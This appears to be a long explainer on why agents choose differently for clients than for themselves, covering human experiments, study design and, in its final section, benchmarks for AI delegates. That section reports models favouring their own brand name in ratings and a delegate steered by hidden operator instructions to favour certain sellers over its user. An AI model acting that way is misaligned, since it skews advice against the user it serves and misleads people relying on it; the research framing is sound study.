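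Of the 48 students who chose in both versions, 32 played essentially the same way, 14 were more cautious with a partner and 2 were bolder. The extra caution lowered the average combined payoff of the two sides from 16.47 to 15.81, so the silent partners would have done better with people who treated the money entirely as their own.

The 17-point difference probably reflects more than how people feel about risking a partner's money. In the paired version, the opponent was also responsible for someone. A student who expected that opponent to be careful had a good reason to pick Hare even if her own attitude to risk hadn't changed.

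### Bids and gambles with other people's money

Ifcher and Zarghamee tested a much wider range of choices in *Behavioral Economic Phenomena in Decision-Making for Others*. They gave 190 students eighteen tasks, including gambles, choices between money now and money later, bids for a travel mug, and a donation to charity. Each student did every task once for themselves and once for an anonymous stranger, and their choices for the stranger did not affect their own payment.

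Students' choices for themselves and for a stranger did not differ significantly on any of the seven well-known biases tested, such as valuing an object more because one already owns it. But students spent more freely on a stranger's behalf. The table compares only the first set of tasks each student did.

| Measure | For oneself | For a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Average bid for the mug | $5.74 | $9.30 |
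| Average bid for stickers or a chocolate bar | $1.44 | $3.33 |
| Gave something to charity | 71.1% | 90.3% |
| Sets of answers that made no consistent sense | 2.8% | 9.0% |

Students bid 62 percent more when buying a mug for a stranger than when buying one for themselves, though they gained nothing by bidding more. Ifcher and Zarghamee suggest that people who don't know what a stranger wants are reluctant to enter an extreme bid such as zero. That reluctance is a little odd, because a bid of zero would have left the stranger with cash to spend as he liked. Some students also seem to have been less attentive, since their answers were inconsistent.

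Students bid less for the stranger's mug if they had already bid for themselves, offering an average of $7.17 compared with $9.30 from those who bid for the stranger first. This strengthens the suspicion that physicians in Mroz's end-of-life survey gave matching answers for themselves and for a patient partly because they answered both in one sitting.

People sometimes take more risks when gambling for others than for themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, in *Do we become more cautious for others when large amounts of money*, offered people a sure sum or a gamble with the same average payoff. In two experiments, with 120 and 276 participants, people took more risks for others when they could win money, but not when they could lose it. In the combined results, the extra risk-taking appeared with large sums but not small ones, the reverse of the caution people show in serious medical decisions.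 However, the sums of up to £1,000,000 were imaginary, and the "large" sums in the experiment with real bonuses were at most £50, so neither closely matches the stakes of a client's house.

Some professionals choose almost the same for others as for themselves. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian advisers, managers and other employees. In one, 271 financial advisers considered a pension investment for either themselves or a client. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 means a strong preference for the risky plan, they averaged 3.45 for themselves and 3.19 for clients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A separate analysis of which plan they picked found more caution for clients, but the other three experiments found no difference on either measure. The adviser experiment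 was too small to detect a slight difference reliably.

Polman and Wu reviewed this conflicting literature in *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020). Mayiwar reports that the average difference they found between people's choices for themselves and for others was 0.10 standard deviations. If half of people would take a gamble for themselves, a shift of that size would change about 4 decisions in 100. But in studies of imagined decisions with high stakes, the differences were 0.66 to 0.78, enough to change about 25 to 28 decisions in 100. A small average therefore doesn't mean that the role effect is small in any particular task.

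### Why choices for others differ

One explanation for people's greater caution when choosing for others is that they fear blame. A surgeon whose patient dies may have to face the family, but nobody blames her for gambling with her own life. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a meta-analysis that fits this explanation. It found that people were 0.33 standard deviations more cautious for others when losses were possible, but not more cautious when only gains were possible. However, the silent partners in Charness and Jackson's game never learned who had chosen for them and couldn't complain, so fear of actual blame can't fully explain the results there.

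*Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes that people who fear blame when choosing for others will prefer a sure gain, for which they can take credit, and avoid a sure loss, for which they would be responsible. They should then take fewer risks with gains and more with losses than when choosing for themselves. In their gambles, Batteux and colleagues instead found more risk-taking with gains and no difference with losses.

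Emotional distance may explain some of these results better. Someone who won't suffer the loss herself feels less fear, so her choice should move closer to the option with the best average result. That could make people take more risks with a stranger's winnings, and it could explain why Ubel's physicians worried less about a patient's colostomy than about their own. But it should also make people take fewer risks to avoid a stranger's losses, and Batteux's participants didn't. Mayiwar asked participants how emotionally aroused they felt, and participants in only one of the four experiments reported less arousal when deciding for others.

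These two explanations would be easy to separate in the medical case if physicians could give advice that nobody would ever trace to them. Their fear of blame should then fade, but their emotional distance should remain.

A third possibility is that people follow norms about what risks they may take for someone else. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, start from the theory that people choose for others whatever society values in the situation. The theory predicts that people will be bolder for others where boldness is admired, and more careful where physical safety is at stake. *Do we make decisions for other people based on our predictions* adds that people who took high risks for themselves seemed unwilling to take them for others. Norms could explain why the effect changes direction between fields, but researchers have to establish the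 norm beforehand, because otherwise the theory can fit any result.

People also project their own tastes onto others. In experiments by Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* (2023), participants learned how another person chose between sure sums and gambles. They then predicted that person's next choices correctly about 80 percent of the time, but when they chose for the person, they picked what the person would have wanted only 76 percent of the time. Their mouse cursors often moved toward the option they liked themselves before turning to the one the other person would have preferred. The article's title somewhat overstates the problem, since most of the errors came from imperfect predictions and only about 4 percentage points came from ignoring correct ones.

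People may start from their own tastes even when predicting what others would choose. Turhan (2026), in *New publication in iScience*, describes a study in which people used their own way of deciding to predict others' choices, except when the other person had very strong attitudes to risk. Many people also apply their own tastes to others on purpose. About 60 percent of Ifcher and Zarghamee's students said they had followed some version of the Golden Rule, such as choosing for the stranger as they would for themselves.

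Projection makes choices for others more like choices for oneself, so it can't produce a self-client gap. But it can hide the loss to a client whose tastes differ from the agent's.

### Measuring the baseline in the same task

Before attributing a gap to incentives, a researcher should measure how similar people choose for others in the same task when they have no conflict of interest. In the mug experiment, people bid $5.74 for themselves and $9.30 for someone else, with no bonus for bidding high. As an invented example, suppose a shop pays people a bonus for bidding high on a client's behalf, and their average bid rises to $10. The bonus adds only 70 cents to the gap of $4.26 between this bid and what people bid for themselves. The other $3.56 would remain if the shop abolished the bonus.

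The calculation for the incentive effect is

*I* = *Y*(client, with conflict) − *Y*(client, without conflict)

Here a positive *I* means that the conflict raises the bid. The agent's choice for herself cancels out of this calculation, but a researcher still needs it to measure the role effect. The method assumes that adding a conflict doesn't change the role effect. That may be wrong if, for example, a chooser who accepts a bonus stops trying to work out what the client wants. Ifcher and Zarghamee leave open whether the goodwill they observed would persist under a conflicting incentive.

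Because of the order effects, each person should make only one kind of choice, or the researcher should rely on the first kind each person makes. The stakes also need to match those in the real decision.

This baseline has to come from real-estate agents, because results from other fields differ. Physicians were more cautious about a patient's death than about their own, students were freer with a stranger's money, and Norwegian managers showed no difference. Researchers can't sensibly subtract any of these figures from the 3.7 percent premium on agents' own houses in Chicago. An agent who feels she has no right to gamble with a client's money might advise him to take a safe offer but hold out for more on her own house. Her own houses would then sell later and for more, even if her commission had no effect on her advice. Researchers could test this by describing the same house and offer to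 many agents, then asking some to decide as the owner and others to advise a client who pays a flat fee.

Johnson and Rehavi's study of childbirth largely avoids the problem, because the obstetrician is choosing for somebody else whether or not the mother is a physician. If obstetricians are equally cautious on behalf of both kinds of patient, the role effect cancels out.

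## Separating incentives, knowledge and preferences

Researchers can isolate each of the other causes of a gap by changing it and keeping the rest the same, much as the childbirth study removes the role effect.

Suppose doctors and nurses have a particular knee operation less often than other people, and a researcher wants to know why. To test whether incentives are part of the reason, she can compare clinics that pay surgeons a commission for each operation with clinics that pay a flat salary, or follow a clinic that switches between the two. She has to assume that the patients are alike under both schemes and that nothing else changed along with the pay. If a clinic drops its commission in the same month that it hires a physiotherapist, either change could explain a fall in operations.

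To test the effect of knowledge, a researcher can compare expert and lay patients of the same surgeons. This assumes that the two groups differ only in what they know, and that surgeons don't do favours for colleagues. She could avoid both assumptions by explaining the operation to a randomly chosen group of lay patients. But an hour's explanation teaches much less than a medical education, so this would probably understate the effect of expert knowledge.

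Preferences are harder to vary, but a researcher can ask fully informed patients what they want before any surgeon has advised them. Their answers help only if they predict what people choose when they are actually in pain, and the studies of dying doctors give some reason to doubt that.

To account for differences between cases, she can match patients with similar scans, ages and symptoms. This assumes that the records contain everything that affects the right decision. That assumption failed for houses whose new kitchens were not recorded.

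### A two-by-two example

The most useful design varies two causes at once. Suppose the researcher finds these rates of surgery (the figures are invented):

| Surgeons' pay | Lay patients | Expert patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 32% | 26% | 6 points |
| Flat salary | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Difference | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points |

With only the first row, she might blame the commission for the whole 6-point gap. But experts also have fewer operations where surgeons earn nothing extra, so 2 of those points probably have another cause. The calculation is

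(32 − 26) − (27 − 25) = 4

so 4 points of the gap depend on pay. The other 2 could come from healthier knees, different preferences or knowledge. If 26 percent of lay patients and 24 percent of experts at the salaried clinics wanted the operation after a full explanation, preferences alone could account for them.

The calculation assumes that if all the surgeons had been paid the same way, the gap in surgery rates between lay and expert patients would have been the same at both kinds of clinic. This can hold even if commission clinics attract people with worse knees, as long as that raises both groups' rates equally. If it raises both by 1 point, the commission adds 4 points to the lay rate and nothing to the expert rate. If patients are equally ill at both kinds of clinic, the commission adds 5 points to the lay rate and 1 to the expert rate. Either way, the 4-point estimate is the difference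 between the two effects, so it understates the full effect on lay patients if surgeons also talk some experts into surgery.

Flat pay can also create an incentive. A salaried surgeon may prefer to operate less because each operation is extra work, in which case the second row includes an incentive effect.

Sorting breaks the calculation when it changes the lay group more than the expert group. Suppose that pay has no effect on any surgeon. Some patients are keen on surgery and 40 percent of them have it, while the rest are reluctant and 20 percent of them have it. These rates are the same for lay and expert patients at every clinic. But commission clinics advertise, and the advertisements attract keen lay patients much more than keen experts. As a result, 60 percent of lay patients and 30 percent of experts at commission clinics are keen, compared with 35 and 25 percent at salaried clinics.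 The lay rate at commission clinics is then

0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 20% = 32%

and the other three rates come to 26, 27 and 25 percent. Every number in the table is the same as before, although the commission now has no effect at all.

Assigning patients to clinics at random would solve this problem. Otherwise, the researcher could ask patients how keen they are before they pick a clinic. In this example, she would find that 40 percent of the keen patients in each of the four groups had surgery, showing that pay made no difference. She could also study a clinic that changed its pay scheme after its patients had signed up.

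She would also need many patients, because the errors in all four rates affect the result. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the 4-point difference is about 2.8 points, so the difference could well be due to chance. She would need roughly 4,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Johnson and Rehavi made this kind of calculation when they compared the HMO's hospitals with others, and their smallest group had only 520 mothers.

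### Patients who follow a script

Researchers can prevent sorting by sending their own patients to doctors. Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011), in *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, trained people to describe mild cold symptoms and sent them to doctors in China. In the first of two experiments, 65 percent of these simulated patients received antibiotics in two large urban areas, compared with 55 percent in a rural area. In the second, pairs of simulated patients visited the same doctor with the same script, except that one patient in each pair mentioned learning online that people with a simple cold should not take antibiotics. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to the patients who mentioned this and told them more about side effects, but the conversations were less pleasant.

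Currie, Lin and Meng (2012) acknowledge in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand* that doctors in this experiment may have assumed patients wanted antibiotics unless they said otherwise. If so, the remark changed both what the patient seemed to know and what the patient seemed to want, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

Currie and colleagues designed a larger experiment that also varied the doctor's gain. At the time, Chinese hospitals earned more than half of their revenue from selling drugs, and doctors' bonuses often depended on the revenue they brought in. Some drug companies also paid doctors kickbacks of up to 20 percent of a prescription's value.

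Fifteen students made 300 visits to 60 Beijing hospitals between October 2011 and January 2012. They all complained of tiredness, a sore throat and a slight fever, and reported a temperature of 37°C. Official guidelines allowed antibiotics only when symptoms and tests confirmed a bacterial infection, so no doctor should have prescribed them on this evidence.

The researchers assigned the students' roles at random. After the examination, some students made the remark about antibiotics. Others asked for a prescription to take to a sister-in-law's drug store, so the hospital would not profit from the sale. Some did both. The table shows how many received antibiotics.

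| Where the student would buy the drugs | No knowledge shown | Knowledge shown | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of buying elsewhere | 63.3% | 43.3% | 20.0 points |
| At the relative's store | 11.7% | 8.3% | 3.4 points |

Removing the gain had by far the largest effect, a fall of 51.6 points. The fall is also evidence about what the doctors believed, which a self-client gap can't provide. A doctor who thought a student needed antibiotics would presumably prescribe them wherever the student planned to buy them. Among students who received a prescription, 15.3 percent got a more powerful "Grade 2" antibiotic in the ordinary visits, but none did when they planned to buy elsewhere.

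However, the story about the sister-in-law may have done more than remove the doctor's gain. A doctor could also have become more careful because a relative who works in a drug store might tell the student that the antibiotics were pointless. A discount card for an outside pharmacy would have been a cleaner test.

Another group of students offered the doctor a pen worth 1.4 yuan, or about 22 US cents, at the start of the visit. If doctors thought patients wanted antibiotics, any who wished to return the favour should have prescribed more. Instead, doctors prescribed antibiotics to 50 percent of these students, compared with 63.3 percent of those who offered nothing. The difference was statistically significant only after Currie and colleagues allowed for differences between individual students. Still, it counts against the idea that doctors were prescribing antibiotics to please patients.

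The evidence that knowledge matters less without a financial incentive is weaker than it looks in the table. Showing knowledge reduced prescribing by 16.6 points less when the hospital couldn't profit, but with only 60 visits of each kind, the standard error is about 10 points, and Currie and colleagues found no statistically significant interaction. Prescribing without the incentive also started at 11.7 percent, so it couldn't fall by 20 points. The proportional reductions were similar, at 32 percent when the hospital could profit and 29 percent when it couldn't. A researcher should therefore decide in advance whether to compare points or proportions. In the knee example the conclusion is the same either way, since the experts' rate is 19 percent lower under commission and only 7 percent lower under a salary.

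Doctors also made less effort when they had nothing to gain. In the ordinary visits, 32.2 percent of those who prescribed something explained how to take it, but none did when the student planned to buy the drugs elsewhere. A study that counted only prescriptions would miss this drawback of removing the incentive.

The published version, *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China* (Currie, Lin and Meng, 2014), reports a different set of experimental conditions. According to *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review of such experiments, the share of visits that ended with an antibiotic fell from 85 to 14 percent when the doctor had no financial incentive. In both versions, the financial incentive mattered most, at least for young, healthy patients with a cold.

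These figures describe the hospitals of that period, and an estimate of the incentive effect can go out of date when the pay rules change. *Weighing patient attributes in antibiotic prescribing for upper respiratory tract infections* (2022) argues that after several rounds of health reform in China, pressure from patients has replaced doctors' pay as the main cause of overprescribing.

### Mystery shoppers as a cross-check

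Simulated patients are one kind of mystery shopper, or undercover customer. Researchers who use them already know the right answer, so they don't need to observe what professionals choose for themselves.

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained people to present different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that suit an adviser's interests, such as chasing recent returns, while others, such as one made up of low-fee index funds, ran against those interests. The advisers encouraged return chasing and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who arrived with a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio.

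Mystery shopping let the researchers see advice make a good portfolio worse. Comparing advisers' portfolios with clients' would not reveal this if the advisers also bought expensive funds for themselves, as they did in Canada. But mystery shopping can't show whether an adviser believed her own advice. If researchers could send mystery shoppers to advisers whose personal account data they already had, they could tell sincere bad advice from advice the adviser didn't follow herself.

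Mystery shopping removes differences between cases because every dentist examines the same mouth. The patient in the Swiss study described earlier was a man in his twenties with a recent X-ray. According to The Journalist's Resource, he had a shallow cavity in one tooth, for which Swiss guidelines recommend brushing and a check a year later instead of a filling.

*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel 2020) used the visits to find out when overtreatment was more likely. On standard visits, dentists recommended unneeded treatment more often when the patient seemed to be of lower socioeconomic status and when their own waiting times were shorter. The number of competing dentists nearby made no significant difference. One could not learn how a dentist treats poorer patients by looking at her own fillings.

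The result for waiting times fits an incentive effect, since a dentist with empty appointment slots has more reason to find work. However, Gottschalk and colleagues didn't assign waiting times at random. Dentists who are bad at diagnosis may also have fewer patients, so the same pattern could come from a lack of skill.

A staged case can also reveal errors that averages hide. Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, took a test vehicle to garages undercover and found that both unneeded repairs and missed repairs were common. Suppose a garage replaces a sound part in 10 of every 100 cars and misses a worn part in another 10. It replaces the right number of parts overall, so if mechanics' own cars need and get replacements at the same rate, the self-client gap is zero, even though 20 of every 100 customers got the wrong service.

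Schneider also varied whether the customer seemed likely to come back. The prospect of repeat business didn't significantly improve the service. A comparison with mechanics' own cars could not have tested this effect, because mechanics don't need to win repeat business from themselves.

Mystery shoppers are usually strangers with simple problems, so professionals may treat them differently from long-standing clients or hard cases. The shoppers' behaviour can also influence the result. The students who posed as patients for Currie and colleagues knew the purpose of the experiment, and some could have seemed more confident in one role than another. The researchers trained them for nine hours to limit this, and found that doctors examined every group about equally carefully before the students mentioned antibiotics or the drug store.

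### Judging a published gap

The following table can help readers interpret a published gap. It assumes the estimates are precise enough to distinguish a real pattern from chance.

| Pattern observed | Explanations it rules out | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|
| A gap, with nothing else measured | None | All five causes |
| The gap disappears when researchers record the cases in more detail | Agents treating similar cases differently | Case differences, including any that the agent's advice could have removed |
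| The gap is equally large under commission and flat pay | The commission as its cause | Knowledge, preferences, case differences or the role effect; interests common to both schemes, such as fear of lawsuits |
| The gap grows with the agent's gain, and clients did not sort between pay schemes | Differences in health or preferences as the reason it grows | Bad advice to people who can't detect it; favours to colleagues |
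| The gap disappears when researchers give clients the experts' knowledge | Preferences or case differences as the main cause | Clients' own mistakes; agents who exploit what clients don't know |
| The gap is equally large in the same task when agents have nothing to gain | A conflict of interest as the main cause | The role effect; agents' beliefs about what clients want |
| There is no gap, but agents and clients both do worse than an outside standard | The agent's good choices for herself as proof that clients lose nothing | Shared mistakes; pay that attracts people with mistaken beliefs; limits on what anyone can get |
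| There is a gap, but mystery shoppers get correct advice | Routine bad advice in simple cases | Preferences or case differences; bad advice in harder cases; less effort after the advice |
| There is no gap, but mystery shoppers get bad advice | Consistently good advice as the reason for the zero gap | Shared mistakes; errors in opposite directions; worse treatment of strangers |

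## What could count as an AI delegate's own choice

Researchers can study professionals' own choices because professionals have houses, illnesses and savings. An AI delegate, a system that buys, negotiates or decides on a person's behalf, has none of these. Most delegates run on a language model, a program that responds to a written prompt. A researcher can write "this $100 is yours" in the prompt, but the model can't spend the money later and loses nothing if it chooses badly. To compare a delegate's choices for itself with its choices for a client, a researcher must first construct a choice that could count as the delegate's own.

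The table lists five candidates. The operator is the company that runs the delegate.

| Benchmark | What the researcher does | What a difference from the client's case measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prompt | Tells the model that the money is its own | The effect of wording about whose money it is | May measure role-play |
| Conflict-removed control | Gives the same delegate the same client's task, without the instruction or payment that sets it against its user | The incentive effect | Misses errors that occur with or without the conflict |
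| Operator's own purchases | Looks at what the operator buys for itself with the same model | The effect of the operator's stake in the result | The two sets of purchases may differ |
| Calculated best payoff | Works out the best result that was available | The whole shortfall, whatever its cause | Needs goals that fit into a formula |
| User's own informed choice | Gives the user the facts and enough time to choose | Failure to do what the user wants | Slow and expensive, and users make mistakes |

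### Playing for itself and for a partner

The self-prompt looks most like the human studies. DeAngelo and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in the game that Charness and Jackson had given to students. In that game, Stag is the risky choice and Hare is the safe one. Two copies of the model played one version in which each played only for itself, and another in which each also played for a teammate who existed only in the prompt. They played 500 sessions of 15 rounds in each version.

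The model picked Stag 61 percent of the time for itself, almost exactly as often as the students. But it picked Stag 76 percent of the time when choosing for a pair, whereas the students became more cautious. The two copies usually settled on the same option and then stuck to it, so the 15,000 decisions in each version are closer to 500 independent observations. Even with only 500 observations per version, the 15-point gap is about five times its standard error.

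DeAngelo and colleagues then changed the wording and left the payoffs alone. The table shows how often the model picked the risky option.

| Change to the prompt | For itself | For a pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 76.0% |
| "Option A" and "Option B" replace the animals' names | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| "You are a man" | 78.7% | 55.6% |
| "You are a woman" | 63.3% | 17.5% |
| A 75-year-old | 73.7% | 42.9% |
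| An introvert | 12.9% | 4.2% |
| An extrovert | 100% | 88.1% |
| A competitive person | 17.9% | 89.3% |

Without the names, the model almost stopped taking the risk. Its training texts probably included economists' discussions of the benefits of cooperating in the stag hunt, and the names may have led the model to draw on that material. The remaining gap of 2 points could be chance if each of the 150 sessions counts as one observation. When the prompt assigned a sex, the gap reversed, and the model became more cautious for a pair than for itself.

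This sensitivity to wording is a serious problem for the self-prompt as a benchmark. When an estate agent sells her own house, there is one sale price, and a researcher can look it up. GPT-4o-mini's rate of risk-taking "for itself", however, ranged from 1 to 100 percent depending on a few words that had nothing to do with the stakes. An auditor who used the original prompt would report that the model takes too much risk with clients' money, but after adding "You are a man", the same auditor would report that it takes too little. Averaging over many wordings would give a steadier number, but somebody would still have to decide which wordings to include.

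### Newer models

Tests on stronger models are less direct. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave models a private payoff that conflicted with another agent's safety. The model could keep a sure reward of 0.35, or pay a fee, *k*, to uncover a hidden danger in the other agent's options. Paying led to a team success worth 1 in total, of which the model received a share, *α*. Paying was therefore privately worthwhile only when

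*α* − *k* > 0.35, or *α* > 0.35 + *k*

With a fee of 0.10, the model needed a share above 45 percent to gain from paying. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this threshold closely, never paying when it would lose 0.05 and always paying when it would gain 0.05. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9 percent of the decisions where paying reduced its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 percent. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain this. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged their own loss and prioritized the other agent's safety.

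A stipulated payoff thus works as a selfish benchmark for Sol in this game, but not for Fable. Fable's generosity depended on the set-up. In a fuller version of the game, where the other player was also a model rather than a fixed script, Fable paid 55.6 percent of the time when checking was free and only 5.6 percent when checking cost 0.15.

Models also tend to share money that a prompt describes as theirs. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, asked eight models to divide a sum with another participant who had no say. Most typically split it equally, whereas people on average keep more than two-thirds. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), every model chose the "balanced" option whenever there was one. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues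 (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, also found mostly equal splits, but the models became more self-interested when the prompt presented the same problem differently, for example as a currency exchange. An agent's choice for itself is a useful benchmark only if the agent tries to get the best result for itself, which these models often did not do.

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, come closer to comparing a model's own tastes with its advice. They tested 54 models released up to July 2026 and kept the 29 that gave competent and consistent answers. One survey asked for the model's "own personal preferences", and another test asked it to advise a user choosing between a gamble and a sure payment. Most Claude models seemed fairly bold in the survey but cautious with users' money. Claude Opus 5 rated its likelihood of going whitewater rafting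 at 5 out of 7, yet advised a user to take a sure $30,000 over a 1 percent chance of $10 million, a gamble worth $100,000 on average.

This looks like a role effect, but rafting and lotteries are different risks. Fish and colleagues got similar results using only the survey's financial questions, so the subject matter is a less likely explanation. The format still differed, since the model rated its own behaviour in one test and recommended a choice in the other. A cleaner test would give the model the same lottery twice, once as its own and once as a user's.

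Even then, the model's "own" answer might be a guess about what the user wants. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) suggests that models may infer a user's beliefs and preferences from the context and choose accordingly, which could explain why the most advanced models it tested were also the most sensitive to context. If so, a self-prompt and a client prompt may both produce guesses about what people want, leaving no choice of the model's own to compare with its choice for a client.

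### Self-preference and stated attitudes

An agency problem requires the agent to have an interest that can conflict with the client's, such as earning a commission. Some experiments seem to show that models have something similar. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), models saw a list of positive and negative words and had to write one of two names after each. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o matched "GPT" with good words and "Gemini" with bad ones 98 percent of the time. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where the model wasn't told what it was, it did so 53 percent of the time, which is about chance.

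Lehr and colleagues then added one line to the prompt. When it correctly identified the model as ChatGPT, the preference for GPT returned, at 94 percent. When it falsely identified the model as Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2 percent, so GPT-4o favoured Gemini almost every time. Models also favoured an invented system called Kingo when the prompt gave them that name. The line "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, so mentioning the name was not enough. Similar biases appeared when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technology.

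A bias like this could cost a client money. Suppose a shop calls its delegate "the Hartwell assistant" and also sells Hartwell-brand kettles. The delegate might overrate those kettles without being told to, and the shop would profit. But the experiments don't show that the model has an interest of its own like an estate agent's interest in her commission. She wants the commission for what she can do with the money, and calling her by a rival's name wouldn't make her want the rival to have it instead. The models' preference changed when one line of text changed, and nothing they chose made them better or worse off. It is better to treat self-preference as a bias that an operator can create, deliberately or not, and to test for it by changing the delegate's name.

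A model's reported attitude to risk also may not reliably predict its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four small models by adding a fixed pattern to each model's internal activity while it ran. Patterns derived from descriptions of risk-loving or adventurous people clearly changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but clearly changed their behaviour in card and balloon games in none of 40. Patterns derived from the models' own choices in those games changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had little effect on questionnaire answers.

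The evidence on larger models is more favourable. Fish and colleagues found that survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice on everyday dilemmas would be, but that its advice on lotteries did not predict this. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks in flying a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing money. Five kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three areas. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

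Some models therefore have stable habits in handling risk. A model can be consistently cautious without gaining anything from caution, so a habit is not an interest either. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found stable profiles and notes that they do not imply that models experience risk. For a client, such a habit acts like a preference effect. A cautious delegate may buy a bold user more insurance than he wants, even if no one profits from the sale.

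### Is the self-prompt still worth using?

A self-prompt, which describes the money as the delegate's own, may still provide a useful benchmark, because a client can lose money whatever the reason for the delegate's behaviour. Suppose a delegate compares 20 offers under the self-prompt but only 5 when the money belongs to a client. The client gets a worse search, and it hardly matters to him whether the model values the money it was told it owns. The conflict-removed control would miss this difference, because the delegate works for a client both with and without the conflict. The self-prompt is also easy to run, and Sol's behaviour in Malenfant's game shows that some models can follow a stipulated payoff very closely.

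But the prompt may only tell the model what sort of character to play. The cautious women and older people in DeAngelo's results resemble stereotypes that a model could easily have learned from its training texts. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B choose among nine numbered locations, where higher numbers meant more reward and more danger. Agents with a cautious persona averaged 3.1 and those with a risk-seeking one averaged 7.2. Without a persona, the model averaged 4.3 alone and 4.0 when it shared the outcome with a partner, so the persona mattered far more than the partner. Asking the model about its reasons might not help much, because the credit and blame that agents assigned themselves did not predict how far they compromised once Okada and colleagues controlled for the distance between the partners' choices.

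Promising a model a reward may not change its effort either. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports a 240-run experiment in which wording about incentives had no detectable effect on how often two models completed their tasks. Giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 percent. But extra computing makes a model more capable, so this result doesn't show that the models tried harder to earn a reward.

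The self-prompt would be more informative if the researcher added a third version that describes the money as a stranger's, in addition to the model's own and the user's. If the model searches as hard for the stranger as for itself but less hard for the user, ownership doesn't explain the difference, and something about the client prompt probably does. If the differences change direction with an irrelevant persona, as they did with GPT-4o-mini, they are poor evidence about how the delegate treats real clients.

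### Taking the conflict away

The conflict-removed control works even if the model owns nothing. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks a delegate to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer identical products, and the delegate doesn't choose the cheaper one. One possible reason is that the system prompt, standing instructions that the operator adds and the user may never see, favours certain sellers. In that case, the delegate is working partly for the operator. The control is the same delegate with the same request and offers, but without those instructions.

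The difference between the two is the incentive effect, which researchers can rarely measure so cleanly in people. They would have to make an estate agent sell a house on commission, erase her memory, put the house back on the market and have her sell it again on different pay. With a delegate they can do this a thousand times, choosing at random which runs include the conflict. The product, the user's wishes and the model's knowledge are the same in both arms of the experiment, and the delegate is choosing for someone else in both, so the role effect cancels out unless the conflict itself changes it. (Tests with sponsored products, described in the next section, use versions of this design.)

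The two prompts should differ only in the conflict. Since models can react to trivial changes, replacing the seller preference with a harmless instruction of similar length would be better than deleting it. Both prompts should also present the offers in the same form. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested 20 models and found that they chose differently when given a description of a gamble's odds than when given its past results. The difference was considerable in conversational models and modest in those built for reasoning.

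The control misses any error that occurs in both arms. Suppose the delegate pays an average of $450 with the seller preference and $420 without it, when the same phonograph is available for $380 (all invented figures). The incentive effect is $30, but the user overpays by $70. The other $40 might come from a careless search or a bias from the model's training, and removing the instruction fixes neither. The Canadian advisers' expensive funds posed the same problem.

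Comparing an agent's results with a calculated best payoff reveals these shared errors. DeAngelo and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini play against a computer that chose Stag or Hare with equal probability. Stag, which pays either 9 or 1, then brings 5 points on average, while Hare always brings 8. The model still picked Stag 36.4 percent of the time for itself and 38.3 percent for a pair, averaging about 6.9 points a round either way. The self-client gap is almost zero, but the model earned about 1.1 points a round less than always picking Hare would have earned. Part of this loss came from learning how the opponent played, and a fair benchmark would allow for that.

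But a formula can leave out what the user cares about. Fish and colleagues found that models often treat lotteries with small prizes as maths problems and pick whichever option pays more on average. A delegate that did this would score perfectly if the benchmark were the average payoff, but it would be a bad delegate for a user who preferred a sure $4 to an even chance of $10.

An operator's own purchases can reveal a conflict of interest that doesn't appear in the AI's instructions. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses an agent who secretly chooses which model to use and how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to spend on a task. Suppose another 50 cents of computing would find the user an offer that is $4 cheaper. An operator on a flat fee gains nothing from the saving, so it may not pay for the computing, though it would when buying its own office supplies.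 An estate agent has the same conflict when deciding whether to hold weekend viewings for a client. A researcher could compare how much computing the operator pays for in each case. The comparison would be fair only for similar purchases, because it makes sense to search longer for a $50,000 server than for a $50 kettle.

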